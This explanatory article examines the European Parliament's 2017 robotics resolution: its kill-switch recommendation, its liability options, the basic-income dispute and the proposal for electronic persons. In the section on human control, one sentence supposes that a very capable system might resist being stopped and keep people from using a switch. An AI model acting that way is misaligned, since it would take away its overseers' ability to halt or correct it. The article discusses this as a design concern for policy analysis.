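# The European Parliament's 2017 call for kill switches in robots

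## How the resolution came about and what force it had

The European Parliament, the elected assembly of the European Union, adopted a resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics on 16 February 2017. Parliament asked for EU legislation on who pays when a robot causes damage, and it annexed an ethical charter for the people who build, test and use robots. In the fourth item of a thirteen-item list in that annex, Parliament told designers to fit robots with kill switches, which let a person stop the machine. The 68 numbered paragraphs of the resolution itself do not mention kill switches.

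The European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. A European Parliament (2017) press release issued the same afternoon gives it as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and the trade press used those figures. The two counts conflict, but both show a majority of more than three to one.

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted the text and steered it through committee as its rapporteur, and it is often called the Delvaux report. In an interview with Weng in *A European perspective on robot law*, she described herself as "not a scientist". She had studied classics and taught until 1989, then held ministries including social security, transport and education before entering Parliament in 2014.

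### What Parliament can ask for

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU legislation, which Parliament then amends and votes on. However, Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows Parliament to request a proposal from the Commission by a majority of all its members, not just those voting. With 751 seats in 2017, that required 376 votes, and both published counts meet that threshold. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons, as stated in the English press release reprinted in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017).

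In paragraph 65 of its 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive, which is an EU law that each member state has to carry over into its national law. Before robot makers had any duty under such a directive, the Commission would have to draft a proposal, Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) would have to agree on a text, and the national legislatures would have to act on it.

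The kill-switch line was even further from binding law. Part of the annex makes recommendations for the directive itself, on matters such as insurance and registration. The rest is the Charter on Robotics, which contains the kill-switch line, and Parliament asked the Commission only to "take into account" the Charter's principles when proposing laws on robots. The preamble to the Charter's code for engineers describes the code as voluntary. The list for designers is titled a "licence", but paragraph 11 of the resolution presents it as a model, and no authority issues it or can withdraw it. A manufacturer who ignored the line in 2017 faced no penalty under the resolution, though machinery law applied separately.

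The Commission did not commit itself to new legislation. In the verbatim record of the debate on 15 February, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, lists EU laws that already applied to robots, among them the Machinery Directive and the new data protection regulation. He told members that the measures needed broader consultation before the Commission could draw conclusions, "including on the possible legislative needs". Jan Philipp Albrecht, speaking for the Greens, said he was somewhat surprised by how reserved the Commission was.

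### From RoboLaw to the plenary

Between 2012 and 2014 the EU funded RoboLaw, a legal research project led from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, which ended with guidelines on regulating robotics. Its case studies were self-driving cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. The resolution has a heading for each of these fields and another for drones. The overlap suggests that RoboLaw influenced the resolution, but the resolution does not name it. The Charter mentions consultation with a European project "dedicated to robotics and neuroscience", but that description hardly fits a project on law and ethics.

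The Legal Affairs Committee decided on 20 January 2015 to set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence, according to *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017). The group, whose main purpose was to draft civil law rules, included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees and heard outside experts. The report justifies EU action on the ground that member states were already writing different national laws, which would hinder a technology that crosses borders. A recital in the resolution adds that Europe should set standards early so that it does not have to follow those set by other countries.

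The Charter came by a second route, through Parliament's technology assessment body, the Science and Technology Options Assessment panel (STOA). STOA's foresight unit managed a study called *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems*, dated May 2016, about machines such as robots, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. The motion that the Legal Affairs Committee sent to the plenary does not mention STOA, but the adopted text cites the study and states in recital W that Parliament drew up the Charter with the foresight unit's help. Delvaux also thanked the STOA team by name in the debate.

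The draft report followed on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study that Nathalie Nevejans wrote for the committee that autumn. Six other committees then sent opinions, parts of which went into the text almost unchanged. For instance, the industry committee supplied the sentence that robots should complement human capabilities and not replace them. The civil liberties committee wanted a principle that a robot "must obey and be controlled by a human being". Paragraph 3 of the resolution contains a similar but milder principle, a guarantee that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times.

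On 12 January 2017 the Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The plenary debated it in Strasbourg on 15 February and voted the next day.

### What the resolution contains

The resolution covers civil uses only and contains no rules for armed robots as such. Under paragraph 64, however, the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military applications, should extend to robotics, and under the Charter users may not modify a robot to work as a weapon. João Pimenta Lopes, a Portuguese member of the left-wing GUE/NGL group, therefore slightly overstated the omission when he called the absence of any reference to military and security uses incomprehensible.

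Parliament did not define a robot itself. It asked the Commission to propose a common definition of the "smart autonomous robot" and its subcategories, and gave five characteristics to consider:

- it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and analyses those data;
- it learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion);
- it has at least a minor physical support;
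- it adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment;
- it is not alive in the biological sense.

The third criterion most affects what the resolution covers. A program with no body, such as one that trades shares, falls outside the definition, although the resolution uses the phrase "robotics and AI" almost throughout. A factory arm that repeats one fixed movement would presumably fail the fourth criterion. The annex has a shorter list, which omits the criterion about life and does not mark learning as optional.

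Alongside the definition, Parliament proposed an EU register of advanced robots, for those categories where registration proved necessary. It asked the Commission only to "consider" a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence, which would give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise and perhaps run the register.

The resolution is mainly about liability. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them. Parliament worried that a robot that learns from its own experience might do harm that nobody could trace to a defect or to a particular person's mistake. It put forward two approaches and chose neither. Under strict liability, the injured person would have to prove the damage and its cause, but not fault. Under a "risk management" approach, the person who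 could have minimised the risk would be liable.

Paragraph 59 lists arrangements for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance modeled on car insurance, a compensation fund for damage that no policy covers, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners or users who pay into such a fund. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up who would cover damage it caused, and up to what amount. The last item is a possible long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Under paragraph 56, responsibility for now "must lie with a human and not a robot".

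The Charter has four parts. The code for engineers starts from four principles familiar in medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and also covers matters such as privacy, accountability and reversibility (the ability to undo what a robot has done). The code for research ethics committees sets out how they should review robotics experiments. The licence for designers is the list of thirteen items that includes the kill switch. Under its final item, designers should obtain a research ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment. The licence for users has eight items, including both entitlements and prohibitions. For example, users may expect a robot to perform the tasks it was designed for, but they may not collect personal information without consent.

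### The dispute over jobs

Two passages about work were among the parts of the committee's motion that divided the plenary most sharply. In recital K, the committee warned that robots might take over much human work without replacing the lost jobs, which would strain pensions and social security. It suggested examining a tax on the work robots perform, or a fee for using them, to fund retraining for people who had lost their jobs. In paragraph 44, it called for a debate on new employment models and on the tax system, "including the possible introduction of a general basic income", a regular payment to everyone. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists the EurActiv headline "MEPs want 'free cash' to address job-killer robots threat" from the day of the committee vote.

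Both passages were more cautious than that, although Delvaux's draft of May 2016 had been bolder. It asked member states to seriously consider a basic income and proposed that firms report what they gained from robots, as a basis for tax and social security contributions. The motion that reached the plenary no longer included the reporting duty, so members could not have struck it out when they voted in February 2017.

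In the debate, Delvaux conceded that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. She argued that the fear was widespread and that politicians should prepare for several outcomes. If work did become scarce, she said, citizens would need an income on which they could live with dignity. She wanted a rational discussion, with expert studies, of a universal income and how to pay for it, and she did not want that discussion shut down before it began.

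Her opponents gave different reasons. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, argued that a robot tax would "simply kill innovation" and drive engineers abroad, leaving Europeans to use robots that others had built. Michał Boni, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), preferred programmes to help workers through the transition. Jiří Pospíšil, also of the EPP, objected that a basic income had nothing to do with the civil law of robots. His objection is hard to dismiss, since the directive Parliament was requesting could not have introduced a basic income.

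On the other side, Evelyn Regner, an Austrian Socialist, wanted the productivity gains from robots shared fairly, whether or not the means was called a robot tax. Her French colleague Guillaume Balas pointed out that the report imposed nothing and was meant only to make people think. Beyond the Socialists, Heidi Hautala of the Greens and Dario Tamburrano, an Italian member of the Eurosceptic EFDD group, defended paragraph 44 as it stood. Tamburrano hoped that the vote would not distort the text.

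The plenary rejected recital K and the second half of paragraph 44. The minutes of the sitting, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll calls on the report, including one on the recital and one on each half of the paragraph. The plenary also dropped from the list of liability options an instrument that would have let consumers collectively claim compensation from manufacturers.

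Delvaux said she was pleased that her report had passed but disappointed that "the right-wing coalition of ALDE, EPP and ECR" had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. ALDE was the liberal group and ECR the conservative one. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* described her as very bitter. The EPP Group's release, *AI* (2017), called the debate timely and said the rules would boost innovation. In Greens/EFA's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, Greens spokesperson Max Andersson also welcomed "an urgently needed debate" on an ethical and legal framework.

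Her complaint was fair about the remedies but less so about the diagnosis. In the adopted text, Parliament still describes lower-skilled jobs as more vulnerable to automation, warns that wealth may concentrate in few hands, and asks the Commission to monitor job losses and study how robots might affect social security. The three groups were not uniformly optimistic about jobs either. Ádám Kósa of the EPP, who spoke for the employment committee, feared that fewer jobs would be created than lost. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, countered that advanced economies with many robots also have high employment, according to Insurance Journal (2017). The German car industry is the usual example. This is a correlation, and it may arise because thriving manufacturers can afford robots.

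MEPs also criticised the proposal for electronic persons in the debate and tabled amendments to it, but it survived the vote. No speaker mentioned the kill switch on 15 February, no one tabled an amendment to it, and its wording passed unchanged from the committee's motion into the resolution.

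## The kill-switch line and what it asks of a designer

In the Charter's licence for designers, the European Parliament wrote that designers should build "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" into their robots, as far as this fits with "reasonable design objectives". Parliament did not define a kill switch or explain in the recitals why robots need one, so a designer who wanted to comply in 2017 had only this sentence as guidance.

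### The source of the wording

The sentence closely follows *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (Riek and Howard, 2014), an American text that proposed fifteen principles for people who study, design or sell robots that deal directly with humans. Laurel Riek, a roboticist, and Don Howard, a philosopher, both worked at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana and wrote the code for We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy. Principle (h) requires obvious opt-out mechanisms, with "kill switches" in brackets as in the Parliament's sentence, "to the greatest extent consistent with" reasonable design objectives.

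Several other phrases in the Charter match their paper:

| Subject | Riek and Howard | Charter on Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| System design | "Trustworthy system design principles are required across all aspects of a robot's operation" | "trustworthy system design principles across all aspects of a robot's operation" |
| Transparency | "Maximal, reasonable transparency in the programming of robotic systems" | "maximal transparency is required in the programming of robotic systems" |
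| Vulnerability | "Human frailty is always to be respected, both physical and psychological" | "respect human frailty, both physical and psychological" |
| Privacy in care | "the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures" | "the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures" |

On system design, Riek and Howard's paper and the Charter share 23 consecutive words. Drafters working separately might both have thought of kill switches, but they are very unlikely to have written the same 23 words or both chosen video monitors as their example of privacy in care. Riek and Howard gave that example, with a "perhaps", for designers of care robots to consider, whereas the Charter puts it in the licence for users.

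Neither the resolution nor the draft report of 31 May 2016, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), credits Riek and Howard. The draft already contained the kill-switch line in its final form. The borrowing is therefore an inference from the wording. The dates are consistent with it, since Riek and Howard dated their paper 4 April 2014 and posted it on SSRN, a public archive of research papers, on 3 April 2016, eight weeks before the draft. The phrases may have come through STOA, whose foresight unit helped draw up the Charter.

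The adaptation also weakened the principle. Riek and Howard's version requires a designer to go as far towards a kill switch as reasonable design objectives allow. Parliament's version omits "the greatest extent" and replaces "required" with "should", so a designer could fit a slow or partial switch and still claim that it was consistent with the robot's design objectives. Neither version was binding, since Riek and Howard were making suggestions to their profession and the Charter's code was voluntary.

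### Whether the line was aimed at runaway AI

A kill switch sounds like a defence against a machine that has escaped human control, and the 2016 draft gives that reading some support. In recital I, Delvaux warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If nobody prepared for this, she wrote, it could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". In her 2016 study for the European Parliament, Nevejans linked the recital to public warnings about AI by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015.

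The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a collection of changes proposed by members of the Legal Affairs Committee, shows that they disagreed about the recital. Kallas and two other liberals, Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg, wanted to delete it. Axel Voss of the EPP wanted to cut everything about control and survival, which would have left the sentence unfinished, ending with "in a manner". Delvaux proposed to replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and keep the rest. In recital P of the resolution, Parliament combined Delvaux's longer horizon with Voss's cut. It stated that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but attached no consequence to that possibility.

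The wording of the kill-switch line did not change during the same months. Members edited the list around it, adding autonomy and self-determination to the values in the list's first item. If they had seen the switch as the remedy for the danger described in recital I, they would probably have revisited the line when they removed that danger from the recital.

The line's apparent origin also points to more ordinary concerns. Riek and Howard deliberately left out science fiction scenarios, such as those in the "Terminator" series and "I, Robot", because such stories distract from problems that are "more mundane but, therefore, more important". Like Parliament, they limited their text to robots with bodies. This excludes programs that run only on servers, which are what many people who worry about runaway AI have in mind.

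None of this settles what Delvaux intended. She tried to keep the survival clause, and she may have thought a kill switch would help with that risk too. But the kill-switch line did not depend on the recital, and its wording suits a hospital robot much better than a superintelligence.

### What the words require

"Obvious" is the most concrete word in the line. It presumably means that a person who has never seen the robot before should be able to find the control, which suggests a marked button on the robot's body rather than a setting in an app. However, a small child or a confused patient could also press such a button, and Parliament offered no guidance on accidental or malicious use.

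"Opt-out" is a strange term for a stop control, because when people opt out of an arrangement, such as a mailing list, it usually carries on without them. Riek and Howard use the term in this sense elsewhere in their paper, when they ask whether people can leave experiments in which a hidden person operates a robot that seems to act by itself. Similarly, under one of the Charter's principles for engineers, a person should be able to make an uncoerced decision about "the terms of interaction with robots". On this reading, a hotel guest who dislikes the robot receptionist opts out by going to a human clerk, and the robot keeps running.

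The words in brackets favour the other reading, in which the person stops the machine. In many cases the two readings call for different designs. Riek and Howard describe shops where a customer can get a service only through a robot sales agent. A kill switch would let the customer stop the robot, but the customer would still have no way to get the service. They also warn that people in therapy, such as children with autism, can become strongly attached to a robot, and that removing it at the end of a project may undo the treatment's benefits. Stopping such a robot suddenly might do similar harm. A careful designer would provide a way to stop the machine and a way to do without it.

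The condition about "reasonable design objectives" is sensible because some devices would be useless or dangerous with an off switch in easy reach. Its weakness is that designers choose their own objectives, and uninterrupted service, a cheaper casing or protection against theft might all count. "Reasonable" implies that someone else could judge their choice, but Parliament did not say who.

The line also leaves out most of what an engineer would need to know:

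- who may press the switch: the owner, the person the robot is touching, a bystander, the police, or the manufacturer from a distance;
- what state the robot should be in afterwards, and how quickly it should get there;
- whether the switch has to work when the robot's software has crashed or its radio link has failed;
- who checks that the switch works.

The licence's ethics review comes before testing, and Parliament provided for no inspection of robots already on sale. A short ethical code can reasonably leave such details to technical standards. Parliament called for more work on robot standards in paragraph 22 but did not mention kill switches there.

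### Reversibility and control at all times

A kill switch stops a robot but does not undo what it has already done. The Charter's code for engineers covers undoing separately, under reversibility, which Parliament called "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot should have a model of which actions it can reverse and how, so that a user can undo the last action or a series of them. A warehouse robot that has put a box on the wrong shelf can fetch it again, but a robot that has given a patient the wrong drug cannot take it back, and stopping it then only prevents further mistakes.

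Taken literally, this principle is hard to reconcile with the guarantee of constant human control in paragraph 3 of the resolution. If control requires reversibility, and humans must always have control, then no robot may do anything irreversible. That would rule out surgery, although Parliament welcomed surgical robots in paragraph 34. The description of the reversibility model allows a milder interpretation, because it covers how to reverse actions "if they are" reversible. A designer could identify the actions a robot cannot undo and have it ask a person before taking any of them.

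Paragraph 3 was not in Delvaux's draft, and it goes well beyond a kill switch. A switch lets a person give one command, and only if that person is within reach, is paying attention and has time to act. The law firm Clifford Chance joked in *Regulating robots a new reality* (2019) that constant control "is of course easy until we don't have control". The joke is a fair comment on paragraph 3, which sets a goal without saying how to reach it. Parliament was more practical in paragraph 33, under which a human surgeon always plans the treatment and takes the final decision to carry it out, so human control begins before the robot moves. However, a very capable system might resist being stopped, and a switch gives little protection against a machine that can keep people from using it.

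### The emergency stop in machinery law

In 2017, the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC, since replaced by a 2023 regulation) already required manufacturers to fit most machines, including most industrial robots, with at least one emergency stop. People had to be able to identify, see and reach the control quickly. It had to stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements, such as opening a press to free a trapped hand. The machine had to stay stopped until someone deliberately released the control, and releasing it could not by itself restart the machine. Manufacturers could use the emergency stop only as a backup to guards and other protection.

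Hand-held and hand-guided machines were exempt from the requirement to have an emergency stop. So were machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop them any sooner than the normal control would.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately loses power to its motors and other moving parts. In a category 1 stop, it uses power to brake under control and loses power only once it is still. In a category 2 stop, it halts under control and keeps its power. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. A heavy saw blade, for instance, may keep spinning for some time after a power cut, so a powered brake can be safer.

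The kill-switch line covered more robots and more situations than the directive, though in much less detail and with no legal force. For factory robots, it was a vaguer version of a rule that already existed. But the directive did not apply to cars, to many household electrical appliances or to machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, whereas Parliament addressed the licence to designers of robots generally. The directive was also about physical danger, and a person may well want to opt out when there is no emergency, for example to stop a robot watching or talking to them.

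### When stopping is dangerous

Two invented cases illustrate why the state of the robot after a stop matters as much as the switch.

In the first case, a care robot is lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair when the patient cries out and a nurse presses the kill switch. If the switch cuts all power and the arms have no brakes, the arms sag and the patient may fall. If the arms have brakes that lock without power, the patient is left hanging in the air, perhaps still in the painful grip that caused the cry. It would be better for the robot to stop moving, hold the patient's weight, and then lower the patient slowly onto the bed while the nurse holds down a second control. The robot needs power to reach this safe state.

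In the second case, a passenger in a self-driving car presses a kill switch at 130 km/h (about 36 m/s). Braking at 6 m/s², a hard but realistic rate, the car needs about 6 seconds and 109 metres to stop. Something has to steer the car and control its brakes during those 6 seconds, so cutting all power could cause the crash the passenger feared. Even a controlled stop would leave the car in a motorway lane with fast traffic behind it. Slowing at 2 m/s² while moving to the hard shoulder would take about 18 seconds and 326 metres, and the passenger would have to trust the automated driving system throughout.

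Handing control to the passenger instead is no easy solution. In paragraph 26, the European Parliament described driver reaction time in an unplanned takeover as vitally important. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres during each second of delay. Riek and Howard had already warned against designs that leave the human operator inattentive when the machine hands over control.

An obvious kill switch on a medical implant can be a hazard because it would make the device easier to attack. Parliament warned in paragraph 39, also added after the draft, that someone could endanger health or even life by hacking devices integrated into the human body, switching them off or wiping their memories. It called for protecting these devices to be a priority. The condition about reasonable design objectives lets a designer leave out the switch or restrict it to a doctor. That may be the best argument for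 the condition, although Parliament did not connect the two passages.

### How the press reported it

The committee vote of 12 January 2017 put the kill switch in the headlines. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), published that day on the science site Phys.org, reported members' warning that the rise of robots "requires urgent EU rules such as 'kill switches'". The story presented a recommendation in a voluntary code as a demand for legislation. Members did want new EU rules, but mainly on liability.

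Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, mentioned the voluntary code and then reported in a separate sentence that robots "should also have" kill switches, so a reader could easily take the switch for an additional, firmer demand. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* was more accurate, reporting that members wanted the code to recommend kill switches so that people could turn robots off in emergencies. But the Charter does not mention emergencies in this context, and adding them makes the line sound more like an ordinary emergency stop than its wording about opting out suggests.

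The term "kill switch" can also be confused with "killer robots", the popular name for autonomous weapons. In engineering, to kill a machine means to shut it off, and Parliament wrote the Charter for civil robots.

In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), a roboticist who had helped write an earlier British set of principles for robots considered the code of conduct the most important of the committee's recommendations, because it explicitly asked designers to innovate responsibly. The roboticist called it "a great shame" that most headlines had been about personhood instead.

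## The proposal to make robots electronic persons

The headlines about robot personhood came from one item in a list, paragraph 59(f) of the resolution. In it, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status under which the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Humans and companies have it, so a company can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Parliament raised the idea of extending it to robots because it feared that victims of robot accidents might not be compensated.

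### The gap in liability law

Parliament set out this fear in recitals AB to AI. To take an invented example, a delivery robot learns over months of trips that cutting across a cycle path saves time, and one evening it knocks down a cyclist.

1. The robot taught itself the shortcut. Under recital AI, robots that learn from their own experience will behave in ways that nobody can fully foresee.
2. Fault-based rules work when the cause leads back to a person who could have foreseen and avoided the harm (recital AD). Here the programmer never wrote the shortcut into the software and the owner did not know about it.
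3. If the cyclist turns to product liability, which depends on a defect (recital AH), the manufacturer can answer that the sensors, brakes and software all worked as designed.
4. The cyclist therefore has an injury but may find nobody to sue (recital AF).
5. The more autonomous robots become, the less they resemble simple tools in someone's hands, so the law may need new rules or even a new legal category for them (recitals AB and AC).

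Parliament made the gap look wider than it was by writing that the Product Liability Directive could cover only "manufacturing defects". Under the directive, a product was defective if it was less safe than people could reasonably expect, so bad design and missing warnings also counted. A court might well decide that a delivery robot that could teach itself to cut across cycle paths was unsafe by design. Nevejans, in her 2016 study for the European Parliament, also thought that some damage from robots' new abilities could be attributed to a defect. But proving a defect in software that has rewritten its own behaviour is expensive, and the directive let manufacturers escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

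The last step is also weaker than it looks, because a legislature can make somebody pay even if nobody was at fault. Parliament acknowledged in recital AD that manufacturers, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. The gap is a good argument for a new liability rule, but it does not show that the robot should pay.

In Recital AG, Parliament argued separately that the traditional rules on contracts do not work when machines choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude agreements. That explains why paragraph 59(f) also mentions robots that "interact with third parties independently".

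### The six options in paragraph 59

Parliament asked the Commission to study six legal solutions when it assessed the impact of a future law:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out;
- (b) a compensation fund;
- (c) limited liability for those who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and regular contributions;
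- (e) a registration number for each robot;
- (f) electronic personhood.

Parliament enacted none of the six options, which are not mutually exclusive. Items (d) and (e) are details of the fund in item (b), and a legislature could adopt (a) to (e) without making any robot a person. Parliament's recommendations for the directive included compulsory insurance and a fund but did not mention electronic persons.

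The English text of item (b) is also incomplete. It says that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, but doesn't say what else the fund would do. In Delvaux's 2016 draft for the European Parliament, the fund could also handle investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. Members removed the idea of robots earning money but kept the first half of the sentence.

### How the wording changed

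Delvaux's draft would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to pay for damage. Parliament's final text dropped the rights, kept the responsibility for damage and added the words "in the long run". Parliament also softened the surrounding recitals. Delvaux had called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, but Parliament asked only whether the ordinary rules were sufficient.

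The formula for sharing responsibility changed even more. Under paragraph 28 of the draft, the more autonomous a robot was, or the more it could learn, the less responsibility other parties would bear. A manufacturer could have reduced its share by building a less predictable machine. Under paragraph 56 of the resolution, more autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. The paragraph also says that, for now, a human must be responsible.

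The new formula leaves unclear who counts as a robot's trainer, because Parliament did not define the term. The delivery robot's trainer could be the manufacturer that wrote the learning software or the courier firm whose daily routes the robot learned from, so a manufacturer might still pass the responsibility to its customers. Paragraph 56 also ties liability to the instructions people give a robot. A more autonomous robot presumably needs fewer instructions, so this criterion may lower someone's liability while the robot's greater autonomy raises it.

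Delvaux's draft had also proposed strict liability "as a rule", its most direct answer to the gap, but Parliament dropped this preference. Kallas, for one, opposed both strict liability and electronic personality because she thought they would place all the responsibility on manufacturers or robots and none on users.

Nevejans may have influenced some of these changes, since she finished her study in October 2016, between the draft and the committee vote. She wanted the term "robots' liability" banned because it implied that a robot could be liable. Parliament replaced it with "civil liability for damage caused by robots" in the numbered paragraphs, although "the liability of robots" remains in the annex.

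### Who would pay

If a warehouse robot destroyed €500,000 worth of a neighbour's goods and the robot's fund held only €200,000, the liability rule would determine who bore the remaining €300,000.

| Rule | What the neighbour receives | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Only the robot is liable | €200,000 from the fund | The neighbour loses €300,000 |
| The manufacturer is strictly liable | €500,000, if the manufacturer is solvent | Nobody; the manufacturer pays whatever the fund does not |
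| Insurance is compulsory, with €1 million of cover | €500,000 from the insurer | Nobody; producers or owners pay the premiums |

If the insurance covered only €300,000, the insurer would pay that amount and the fund would pay the remaining €200,000. Insurance would work just as well if the robot were an electronic person, but the neighbour would be paid in full because of the insurance, not because of the robot's legal status.

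If the robot injures the neighbour instead, a court could award the full €500,000, because under paragraph 52 a future law could not limit the type or extent of damages for harm other than property damage just because a robot caused it. But if the robot alone is liable and has €200,000, the neighbour still cannot collect the other €300,000. Electronic personhood therefore meets Parliament's own condition only if an insurer, a larger fund or a human covers the shortfall.

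### Rights for machines

Members across the political groups opposed the proposal in the plenary debate. José Bové, a French Green, said the law of persons had so far covered only humans and groups of humans. Marijana Petir, a Croatian EPP member who had tabled amendments against the status, said robots were lifeless objects. Pospíšil said European law had recognised natural and legal persons for two thousand years, and he did not want to add another kind without a much longer debate.

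Nevejans had asked in her study which rights a robot would have. A care robot with a right to pay might demand a salary before looking after an elderly person, and a robot with a right to life might refuse to enter a dangerous area, so nobody would buy such machines. The objection holds against the draft, but Parliament removed the draft's reference to rights. Legal personality also does not have to include every right that humans have. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly so that nobody could own it, and the United Nations is a legal person without the rights of a state. An electronic person would still need a few rights, such as holding the money in its fund and defending itself in court.

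Nevejans was also the driving force behind an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, according to *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018). The signatories rejected three possible models for a robot's legal status. They thought that treating robots as natural persons might give them human rights, which would conflict with European human rights law. They rejected the company model because a company needs people to represent and direct it, and the trust model because a trust, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, needs a human trustee. They called the whole idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018).

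Reports of the number of signatories differ because people kept signing. Delcker counted 156 experts from 14 countries on 11 April. Two days later there were 162, according to Hansens in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. UP Magazine gave 220, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 by 8 June.

The Utrecht University seminar behind the RENFORCE post raised two more practical doubts. It was unclear whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person, since the treaty article that Parliament relied on is meant for the internal market. It was also unclear which robots would qualify. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control. Even the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few fixed rules, arguably takes decisions in that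 sense. A court would need a much clearer test to tell an electronic person from an ordinary machine.

Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April. She said that the signatories had read only part of the report, and that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had asked only for a study of the legal status. She added that she preferred the risk management approach, under which the person best placed to prevent the harm is liable for it. She told Delcker that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that "maybe at the end of the day" people would conclude that electronic personality was not a good idea.

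The text supports Delvaux on the main point. In paragraph 59(f), Parliament asked for a study, but several critics wrote as if it had already chosen the status. In the debate, Arne Gericke of the ECR group quoted the item as an instruction to create electronic persons, leaving out that the Commission was only to consider it. However, Delvaux had put the rights into the first draft herself, and a less loaded term than "person" would have avoided much of the confusion.

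### Liability shields

A more practical objection is that electronic personhood would let people avoid paying for harm they could have prevented. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, workers and other civil society groups and advises the EU institutions, took this view in *Sztuczna inteligencja* (Muller, 2017), an opinion it adopted on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. In a later position paper, EESC (2019) repeated that legal personality would weaken the preventive effect of liability law and create a moral hazard. Manufacturers who pay for accidents have a reason to build safer robots, but much of that reason disappears if the robot's fund pays and the manufacturer's contribution is fixed.

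Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics who signed the open letter, told Delcker that Parliament's position was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Delcker found some manufacturers among the supporters of electronic personhood, but the VDMA, the German engineering industry's association, had opposed it from the start. Its robotics director, Patrick Schwarzkopf, said that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that such a framework would be bureaucratic and stunt the development of robotics (Fortune, 2016). The industry as a whole was evidently not seeking electronic personhood to avoid responsibility, though individual firms could still have used it that way.

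The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the objection in 2017 with examples of unusual legal persons. One was the International Tin Council, which states had set up to support the price of tin. It borrowed heavily and could not pay its debts after the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the Council. An electronic person with an empty fund could leave an injured person in the same position.

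Defenders can reply that courts sometimes hold a company's owners liable, but courts do this rarely, and only when they can find someone who was using the company as a front. The owner of a robot that had learned harmful habits on its own could truthfully say that nobody had directed it. A legislature could instead require a large fund or ample insurance before registering an electronic person. That would protect victims, but it could require the same of the manufacturer or owner without creating a new person.

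In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also found no need to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing persons or organisations can be held responsible for the harm. The group warned that an electronic person would need its own assets to meet claims against it, and that its liability would then be limited to the value of those assets. It preferred strict liability for whoever operates a robot that exposes the public to increased risk, with compulsory insurance where necessary. Parliament itself turned against legal personality for AI in its 2020 resolution on liability.

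### The comparison with companies

Supporters of electronic personhood often answer that the law already treats companies as persons without pretending they are human. In the debate, Regner reminded Gericke that many kinds of company have legal personality. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have a personality "like companies have", and that this did not mean a robot was conscious or could marry. The idea dates back at least to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV treated monasteries as persons.

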